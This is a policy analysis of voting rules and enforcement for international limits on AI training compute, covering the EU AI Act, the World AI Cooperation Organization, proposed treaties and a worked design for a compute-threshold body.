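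A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the extra duties apply if the Commission disagrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, but it then has to make the case that the model poses systemic risk.

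A developer whose model crosses the threshold may still finish training the model and sell it, whereas a fleet that reaches its catch limit must stop fishing. The developer must test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Governments can accept this type of threshold more easily than a ban, because their companies lose some time and money but keep the model.

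The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Foreign developers accept the rules to enter a large market, much as foreign ships accept inspection to enter a port. The Act does not cover models trained and used only outside the EU, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### How the EU can change the number

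The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which changes limited parts of a law under powers granted in that law. It must first consult experts from each member state. Under Article 97, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, the delegated act enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months of notification. Either can extend this period by three months.

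This is tacit acceptance, which the EU also uses to update its bluefin tuna rules. The EU's founding treaties set the majorities needed to object. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720. Because the Council is not voting on a Commission proposal, it needs the stricter form of qualified majority, which is 20 of the 27 member states with the usual share of the population.

If eight governments decline to object, the Council therefore cannot block a delegated act, even if the other 19 oppose it. By comparison, a third of the parties can stop an amendment to the shipping treaty MARPOL. A successful objection by either Parliament or the Council cancels the act for the whole EU, but no member state can opt out alone. A government that dislikes a new threshold may have a better chance of stopping it by lobbying Parliament than through the Council.

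Even Parliament finds it difficult to object. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to classify some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. Many members strongly opposed this, but Parliament voted 328 to 278 against objecting, with 33 abstentions. An objection needed 353 votes, a majority of the 705 seats at the time, so it would have failed even if everyone who abstained had supported it.

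The procedure is still much faster than passing a new law. The AI Act took more than three years, from the Commission's draft in April 2021 until the EU completed it in June 2024, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, scrutiny lasts at most six months, although drafting and consultation take additional time.

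The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold yet. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but whether the threshold should go up or down is debatable. The EU should raise it as training runs grow if it wants to cover only frontier models, but lower it as better methods reduce the compute required if it wants to cover every model with a given dangerous capability. A single number cannot serve both aims for long, so the Commission's power to designate individual models may prove more important than its power to change the threshold.

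### Enforcement by the Commission and by national authorities

The European Commission, through its AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most applications built with AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

| Subject | Main enforcer | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those above 10^25 FLOP | Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million |
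| High-risk systems, for example in recruitment or credit scoring | National authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million |
| Banned practices, for example social scoring | National authorities | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million |

The division is less clear when one company develops both the model and the application. Article 75 of the original Act gave the AI Office power to supervise such applications too, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed making that power exclusive. The proposal was part of a package that became an amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute has published online as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

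The Commission can demand documents from a model's developer, examine the model, and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Central enforcement avoids a weakness of the fisheries commissions, which depend on each government to police its own fleet. France cannot quietly excuse a French AI developer from the duties on frontier models. The methyl bromide problem does not arise either, because EU regulations apply directly. But central enforcement makes the system depend on one institution, which can be slow, understaffed or reluctant to provoke the governments of foreign developers. A worldwide body would have more trouble obtaining these powers, since few states outside the EU let an international official fine their companies.

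### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organisation is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The first signatories included Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Iran, Viet Nam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

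WAICO's voting rules are close to those of ICCAT. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains that a Council of all members takes decisions by consensus. If members cannot agree "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of those present and voting can decide. WAICO's rules of procedure will presumably settle who judges when members have reached that point. The quorum is two thirds of the membership.

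Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision if all 29 original signatories joined. The quorum would then be 20, and two thirds of 20 is 13.33, so a proposal would need 14 votes if all 20 members voted, or 13 if one abstained. The table gives the smallest number of yes votes needed to pass a proposal at a meeting with a bare quorum.

| Member states | Quorum | Yes votes needed if all present vote | Yes votes needed if one abstains |
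|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 17 |

The row for three members matters because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that one vote could then decide for the whole organisation. That could happen only if one member were absent and another abstained, since two voting members would have to agree. His wider concern is still reasonable, because three states could set the financial rules and working procedures before most signatories had joined.

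China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, as recorded in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). In their Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) quote a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members. The agreement therefore needed two more ratifications at that point. A signatory is not yet a voting member, although official statements call all 38 founding members.

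WAICO's decisions on AI rules probably do not bind its members. The functions Magliveras lists include matching supply with demand, helping countries build AI capacity, coordinating technical standards and sharing good practice. He raises the possibility of legally binding guidelines but identifies no article empowering the Council to adopt them. Without that power, a two-thirds vote would decide only what the organisation recommends, much as in an advisory fisheries body. Members would still owe their annual contributions, and a state must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

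China's own description also suggests that the body is meant more for cooperation than for restraint. 曹 and 孙 quote the spokesman as saying that it will focus on practical cooperation with developing countries and on building their capacity. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the body as an answer to the call of the "Global South", or developing countries. These aims could attract governments that have no frontier developers and want access to the technology. They would have less reason to join a body that mainly limited training runs in a few rich countries.

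The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes military training runs. Companies and individuals may contribute money if the Council approves and the contribution does not distort the organisation's purposes. If WAICO ever set standards for AI developers, these conditions would have to prevent developers from using donations to influence their regulator.

A stronger WAICO would still have a membership problem. Magliveras expects the EU to stay out because it has its own law, and thinks the founders are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America. WAICO could bind China and perhaps many countries that buy AI services, but unless the United States joined, it could not bind the country with the largest share of the hardware.

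### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Each party can either apply the same obligations to private companies or address the risks they pose by other means. The EU and Norway have chosen to apply the obligations, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

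The convention creates a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and propose amendments, but cannot impose new obligations by vote. An amendment needs approval from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party, so any party can block it by doing nothing. The Conference therefore could not set or revise a binding compute threshold under its existing powers.

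The treaty had 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The Dutch database records the EU's approval on 15 May 2026, although Magliveras wrote that no signatory had ratified the treaty. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

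### Governments' positions in late 2026

In September 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for an international institution for AI. The call represents at most 47 states (if none of the 20 belongs to the EU), about a quarter of the UN's 193 members. That is more than enough to found an organisation; WAICO, for example, needs only three ratifications. But the founders could not bind states that did not join.

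The United States opposes efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI governance, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025. The Council has the clearest power of any UN organ to bind all UN member states, but the United States could veto a compute limit there even if the other fourteen Council members supported it.

The US government has been more willing to deal with China directly. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next round due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Talks between two governments involve no majority vote, and either can refuse any proposal. But they could produce the agreement between leading AI states that a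 larger body would need before its votes could have much effect on frontier development.

The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras points out that these initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that governments are not using them to discuss a treaty. The panel could still supply the expert advice that most technical measures start from.

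The UN General Assembly has planned a meeting for 15 December 2026. It can adopt important resolutions by two thirds of the members present and voting, or 129 votes if all 193 take part, and no state has a veto. Its resolutions on AI would be recommendations, but it can also start treaty negotiations. In December 2017 it started negotiations on the high seas biodiversity agreement, which entered into force just over eight years later.

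## Who would decide in proposed AI treaties

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would limit training compute worldwide. The drafts are fairly detailed about the limit and what governments must do at home, but they differ much more over who could change the limit later. One doesn't specify a vote, one gives the decision to two governments, and another lets a majority of 15 decide.

### A yearly review without a voting rule

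*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earlier full treaty drafts. It would ban models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and require governments to regulate those above 10^21. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it would cover military systems. Each party would have to enforce the ban at home, report the location of its large concentrations of chips, and test emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification.

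The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The text has no voting rule for that meeting, so under general treaty law a new threshold would probably bind only the parties that accepted it. A state could therefore opt out by doing nothing. The parties also promise to negotiate an agency that would adjust the thresholds, but the text does not settle how the agency would decide. A state could leave the treaty with six months' notice.

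A yearly review may also be too slow. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Heim and Koessler argue for revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. One estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall by only about 17 per cent between reviews held every two months.

### A council of two

The most detailed rules on who decides are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

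The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The ten-thousand-chip run in the earlier example would reach this limit in about three days. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

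An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would set policy and appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. Both members would have to agree to anything the Council did, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. The Council could invite other parties to its discussions, but they would have no vote. Council members would pay the whole regular budget.

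If delay would endanger security, the head of the technical body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A developer that expected Washington or Beijing to withhold approval could therefore postpone its training run until the change lapsed.

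The procedure for less urgent changes is unclear. Article III has the technical body propose them, so both governments would have to approve a new threshold. Article XIV instead lets the body make the changes itself, subject to a veto, so the governments' silence would be enough. The draft sets no deadline for a veto.

If the Council deadlocks, the existing ban stays in force. Scher and colleagues regard this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But Council members' vetoes also make the limits hard to tighten. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, then after three years of deadlock a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what had taken 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. The draft restricts research on more efficient training to prevent this, but each Council member can also veto changes to the list of restricted research.

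The draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to be on site for each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and to approve it in writing, and either side can refuse. A Brazilian university training a medium-sized model would need permission from both governments, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work. Because the draft names the two countries, a country that later joined the Council would not automatically gain the same power.

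Other parties have no vote on the articles either. They can attend a review conference every three years and can recommend amendments, which the Council can decline to adopt. An amendment takes effect when the Council's members agree, and no other party has to ratify it. This goes further than the Montreal Protocol, under which controls on a new substance require ratification.

The draft gives parties no right to object to individual measures. A party can only leave the whole agreement, with twelve months' notice, and during that time it must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If the United States left, China would be the only original Council member remaining, and the draft has no rule for that situation.

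Governments would have extensive duties at home. Within 120 days, each would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to go unmonitored would be too slow for most banned training. Each government would also have to update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give an agency the power to penalise banned research, changing its laws where necessary.

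The consensus rule weakens enforcement against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If a party suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council has to agree unanimously, and the draft does not exclude a member from the decision when its own site is under suspicion. Either country could therefore block an inspection of a data centre on its territory or a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. To compensate, the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, whose intelligence services would check compliance independently.

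By contrast, a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities without a prior vote, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. Such a party could therefore attack a Council member's data centre without anyone's consent, although an international inspection of the same data centre would need that member's consent.

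Scher and colleagues give several reasons for having few decision-makers. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without them. An agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve changes. A small council with separate national verification also requires each power to give up less autonomy, which matters because neither trusts the other. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow because of the two powers' influence, the offer of security and access to AI infrastructure, and, if necessary, sanctions. They accept that the political will for their plan does not yet exist.

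### The same ban under majority voting

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP thresholds and much of the same wording, but gives the decisions to a larger body.

Each party would have one vote in a Conference. A 15-member Council would make most decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats without a veto, and the Conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms, with a fair geographical spread. The Council would seek consensus on technical changes for 24 hours and then vote.

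| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | The United States and China | Majority of Council members voting |
| Allow a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | The agency; no reply within 30 days counts as approval |
| Order a challenge inspection | The United States and China | Majority of the Council |
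| Exempt an activity from the limits | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes | Two thirds of the Council |
| Amend the articles | The United States and China | All parties, or no rejection within 90 days if the Council recommends it |

If all 15 members voted, eight could change a threshold for the whole world. The quorum is ten, so if only ten members attended, six votes could be enough. The ten elected members could hold a valid meeting without any of the permanent ones. If all ten agreed, they would have the two thirds needed to appoint the agency's head. Article III does not state what majority the Conference needs, although the Conference adopts the budget and revises the annexes.

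Neither draft's rules on decisions and amendments let an outvoted state opt out of a new threshold. However, the majority-vote draft lets any state veto changes to the articles. If the Council recommends an amendment, silence counts as acceptance, but a single rejection within 90 days defeats the amendment for all states. Silence also counts as acceptance under MARPOL, but one small state cannot defeat an amendment.

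*If Anyone Builds It* states that it was not written by policymakers or experts in international law. It proposes the larger body for a world in which many governments already recognise the danger, and mentions a US–China agreement as an alternative. It acknowledges that more central control requires more trust. A government that did not trust the others would want to know how it could stop a bad decision. Under this draft, the United States and China would each have one of 15 votes on where to set the threshold.

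### Safety institutes and certified countries

Some proposals give more power to technical bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only with strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the companies' information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

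Each country's power would depend partly on which tests its institute could carry out. The most sensitive tests need deep access to a model and security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would have to rely on its results. Even if every institute had an equal vote on a pause, the home institute would control much of the evidence. Membership was also uneven when the paper appeared in early 2025. Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had institutes. China had no official national institute, but five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

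In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would set standards and certify countries that enforced them. Each government would regulate its own companies. To keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A government could refuse the standards, but its companies would lose customers abroad, and that pressure would replace direct international enforcement. Aviation authorities can similarly refuse to recognise certificates issued under weaker safety rules.

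The organisation could be part of the United Nations, an independent intergovernmental body, or a non-governmental one. The choice would affect who wrote the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest the International Organization for Standardization as one model. Each country has one member in it, which can be a public or a private body. If the AI organisation copied this, private bodies could help decide which countries had access to the market.

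In 2025, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed an International AI Agency to monitor national regulation of frontier models. Countries without a certified regulatory system would not be allowed to import advanced chips.

Both schemes work best against countries that depend on others. If the United States lost its certificate, certified countries would have to give up American AI services and perhaps American chips. Many might prefer to break the trade rule. Knowing this, the body deciding on certificates might be reluctant to fail the United States, whatever voting rule the body used.

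### Chips that check the votes

All these plans rely on governments to apply a new rule at home. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the 2025 paper whose model of an AI race was discussed earlier, describes a way to avoid most of this step. Each AI chip would contain a secure processor that enforced limits on how the owner could use the chip. The chip would accept new limits only with digital signatures from the required governments, which could be particular named states or any k out of n states.

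If ten states hold signing keys and the chips require seven signatures, four refusals are enough to block a change, because only six states are left to sign. In general, if n states hold keys and k signatures are required, n − k + 1 refusals block a change. The number is the same in an ordinary vote that requires k votes in favor, provided all n members take part. Abstaining would have the same effect as voting no, because the chips count only signatures.

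With these chips, seven signatures would change what the hardware could do in all ten countries. Each new rule would take effect without waiting for a parliament, and a government could not quietly neglect its duty to apply it. National authorities would still have to require companies to install the chips, look for smuggled or altered ones, and deal with older hardware.

The paper identifies collusion as a danger, because seven of the ten states could agree on rules that crippled the other three countries' chips. In a fisheries commission, an outvoted government can object or, at worst, refuse to enforce the measure. Here, it would have to break into the hardware to avoid the rules. Requiring nine signatures would make collusion harder, but two states could then block any change, including an urgent one. If the chips required signatures from both the United States and China, no group could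 act without them, but the two could still block everyone else.

The effect of a voting rule also depends on what happens when too few parties sign. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option for discouraging withdrawal, in which chips would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their licences. If renewal also required seven of ten parties, four that refused could impose a ban by shutting the chips down, which is a much greater power than keeping the old limits in place.

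The technology is not ready for either use. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing sufficiently secure mechanisms would take two to five years, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. Until such mechanisms exist, their draft relies on inspectors with continuous access to the chips.

### Great-power control or wider voting

The main argument for great-power control is that the United States and China would not join a body that could outvote them on their most important technology. This is plausible, because states with distant-water fishing fleets insisted on a separate voting chamber for decisions about tuna, which matters far less to national security than frontier AI.

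But an agreement also needs other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A US–China pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last only a couple of years before the next country caught up. The two powers also depend on others for hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of those chips. The Netherlands would have to restrict its exports and accept monitoring without a vote on the rules. Taiwan could not easily become a party, so both MIRI's draft and the book's suggest that it declare itself bound, as it does for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

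MIRI's researchers allow for this by letting the Council expand, but every new member would also gain a veto. Under consensus, including more countries makes decisions slower. Majority voting avoids that problem, but it requires great powers to accept that they may be outvoted.

Even a council of two members may not act quickly. The southern bluefin tuna commission had three members when it deadlocked over catch limits in the 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union needed only each other's agreement to run their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. A small council is fast when its members agree. If they disagree, a Council of 15 that votes after 24 hours would be faster, but the vote would achieve little if it went against a superpower that then ignored it.

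The case for wider voting is strongest for decisions that don't restrain the great powers much. Whether a hospital in Kenya may train a medium-sized model has little effect on the race between the United States and China. Giving each country a veto over that decision does little for security and may make other governments less willing to join. The case is weaker for raising the threshold, which could let one of the two rivals overtake the other.

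MIRI's draft treaty asks other countries to accept unequal terms that two governments could later rewrite. Supporters of great-power control can cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, since 191 states have joined it even though it recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. But those states knew the terms when they joined. An amendment needs the support of a majority of all parties, including the nuclear powers, and binds only states that ratify it.

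Legitimacy would be a problem inside the United States too. An amendment would bind the country internationally as soon as its representative on the Council agreed, without a vote in the Senate. In the methyl bromide case, American judges worried that changing treaty obligations in this way might be unconstitutional. Congress could pass a law to carry out each change, but that would make the procedure much slower.

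Scher and colleagues reply to the related worry that their plan would encourage authoritarian rule. They argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company might end up controlling superintelligence. A council of two governments spreads power more widely than that. This is a good reason to prefer their agreement to an uncontrolled race, but it does not show that two governments should decide everything, since the 15-member Council could impose the same ban.

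Weighted voting is a possible compromise. Forethought has suggested Intelsat, the satellite organisation that gave its heaviest users the most votes, as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. The leading country keeps the most influence, while its partners receive some votes and a share of the benefits. This model suits a joint project better than a treaty to limit AI development. Votes based on computing capacity would give most power to the country that a limit would restrict most. They would also give China very little power and therefore almost no reason to join. The United States founded Intelsat with its allies and other friendly countries, and the Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik.

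## A worked design for compute and models

Suppose 30 states create an AI body that can set a binding compute threshold by vote, a power no international organisation yet has. The members are the United States, China, eight states with moderate computing capacity and 20 with very little. The membership, the rules and the smaller states' shares of compute are illustrative, but the American and Chinese shares come from published estimates.

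In each member state, a developer needs a licence before it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must also run prescribed safety tests and protect the model from theft. A government that loses a vote has 120 days to object. If it objects, it must give reasons, adopt an equivalent measure and accept a review panel, as in the South Pacific fisheries organisation.

### What members could change by vote

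The founding treaty would contain the body's purpose, any outright bans, the rules on membership and voting, and a decision on whether the limits cover military computing. Changing any of these would change what governments agreed to when they joined, so it should require ratification. Members could vote to change the compute threshold, the required tests, the size at which a data centre must report, and the security standard.

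Some rules, such as those on security, need to be easy to change. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of protection for AI developers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no company then met the third level, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Members might begin by requiring the second level and vote for a higher one as companies improved.

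A compute threshold is harder to classify, because a very low one would work like a ban on ordinary research. The treaty could therefore let members move the threshold by vote only between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP. This range might not last long. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would pass 10^28 FLOP in less than two years. A wider range would last longer, but parliaments would hand over more power by ratifying the treaty.

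### One proposal under three voting rules

A member proposes lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act. The ten-thousand-chip run in the earlier example, at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would then need a licence. The number of other models that would need one is hard to predict. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed various thresholds, but warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times higher.

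Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. For illustration, the table assumes that the eight middle states hold 2 per cent each and the 20 small ones 0.1 per cent each, which accounts for the remaining 18 per cent. It also assumes that every member votes.

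| Voting rule | Smallest group that can pass the proposal | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, one vote each | Any 20 states | Any 11 states |
| Two thirds in each of two chambers | 7 of the 10 states with more compute and 14 of the other 20 | 4 of the 10, or 7 of the 20 |
| Two thirds of votes weighted by compute | The United States alone | The United States alone |

If each member had one vote, the 20 small states could impose the lower threshold on everyone else, although they have only 2 per cent of the compute between them. The other ten members would be one vote short of blocking it. Separate chambers prevent this, but the two leading powers, the United States and China, would still need two allies in their chamber to stop the proposal. Without those allies, states with as little as 15.4 per cent of the compute could outvote them.

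If votes depend on compute, the United States decides alone, because it has more than two thirds of the total. An 85 per cent threshold, like the IMF's for amendments, would force it to find partners, for example China and two middle states. China could then block a proposal with the help of three middle states, but the United States could still block one alone.

The same votes can produce different results under different voting rules. Suppose the United States and China oppose the proposal, the middle states favour it by 5 to 3, and the small states favour it by 16 to 4. It passes by 21 to 9 if each state has one vote. It fails in the chamber of states with more compute, where it gets five of the seven votes it needs, and it fails under weighted voting, where it wins only 11.6 per cent. If the United States changed sides, the proposal would pass under weighted voting with 83.6 per cent,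 but it would still be one vote short in the chamber.

The IAEA offers a milder form of protection. Its board has 35 seats, 13 of which go to states with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Choosing the agency's head takes two thirds of the board, so 12 votes can block a candidate if all 35 members vote. The 13 can therefore protect themselves as a group, although none has a veto.

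The two-chamber rule seems the best of the three for the AI body, because neither states with compute nor states without it can dictate to the other group. It does not settle what happens when an outvoted great power objects.

### Coverage after objections

Coverage measures how much of the regulated activity a measure still binds:

coverage = 1 − the objectors' combined share of frontier compute.

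The table uses Epoch AI's shares for the United States and China. These shares count all AI chips, so they are only a proxy for shares of frontier compute.

| Objectors | Their share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten small states | 1% | 99% |
| All 20 small states | 2% | 98% |
| China | 10% | 90% |
| United States | 72% | 28% |
| United States and China | 82% | 18% |

Counting objectors would therefore be a poor way to decide when a measure lapses. Under the Indian Ocean rule, 11 small states could cancel a threshold that still covered 98.9 per cent of compute, while an objection from the United States alone would not cancel it. The AI body could instead cancel a measure when objections reduce its coverage below 50 per cent of compute, much as MARPOL counts the objectors' tonnage. Other members would then not have to restrain their companies while most of the world's compute was exempt. But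 the United States would be the only member able to cancel a measure alone, and China might refuse to join on those terms.

The results depend on how one counts compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, so an American objection would leave coverage of 25 per cent and a Chinese objection 85 per cent. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose figure excludes smuggled chips. By that measure, a Chinese objection would leave coverage of almost 95 per cent.

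Coverage without the United States may also be shrinking. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. An American objection would leave only 22 per cent of the newest capacity covered.

The United States and China matter even more for frontier training alone. Poleg adds up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that the two countries account for nearly all of it. If both objected, coverage on this measure would be close to zero, compared with 18 per cent in the table.

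The body would also have to decide which government is responsible for a chip. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a firm is headquartered from where it operates, and note that neither alone establishes government control. The chip's user may be in yet another country. An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) describes chips in Malaysia that a customer in Shenzhen uses remotely.

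If responsibility follows the chip's location, Chinese companies that rent chips in other member states would still have to follow the limit even if China objected to it. ServerNews reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to compute equal to 4.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 1 million of it through foreign cloud services. On those figures, about 22 per cent of the compute available to China would stay under the host countries' rules, provided the hosts were members and had not objected. The true share could be quite different. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with confidence only that the figure is within an order of magnitude.

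Even with coverage at 99.9 per cent, a single small objector could host a run that the measure was meant to control. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, puts global AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a state with 0.1 per cent of that would have 17,100. If each could perform 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40 per cent of that speed, together they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 169 days, or a run of 10^25 FLOP in 17 days.

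Coverage is therefore a better guide to the risk of misuse than to the risk of loss of control. To judge the risk of loss of control, members also need to know how many objectors can train a dangerous model. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that China's best models are only around six and a half months behind. A 10 per cent gap in coverage could therefore matter a great deal if China were the state not covered.

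### Delay against compute growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The central estimate is higher than the 3.7-fold growth implied by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g^t over a delay of t years.

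| Delay | Fourfold growth a year | Fivefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days (the AI body's objection window) | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Six months (ICCAT) | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 16 months (minimum for shipping rules) | 6.3 times | 8.5 times | 10.9 times |

Even the shortest delay gives developers time to avoid the new threshold. Ten thousand chips like those in the earlier example can perform about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 120 days. A company could start a training run on the day of the vote and finish it before needing a licence, even if the run used four times the new threshold.

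A longer delay also makes a fixed threshold unsuitable for its original purpose. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is one fifth of the compute used for Grok 4. If compute grew fivefold a year, after 16 months the threshold would be about one forty-third of the largest run, and a rule meant for a few frontier models would apply to many others.

Growth in training compute may slow before any such body exists. Longer training runs have supplied roughly a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could make up for the loss by using more chips, so a slowdown is far from certain.

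Members could shorten the delay by applying a new threshold provisionally from the day of the vote. General treaty law lets states apply a treaty before it enters into force if they agree, and the founding treaty could extend this to technical measures. Developers would then gain nothing by rushing to finish training. But an outvoted government would have to enforce a rule it could still reject, perhaps before its parliament had seen the text. If objections later cancelled the measure, companies would have postponed their training for nothing. Exempting outvoted states from the provisional rule would solve these problems for them, but give their developers a 120-day head start.

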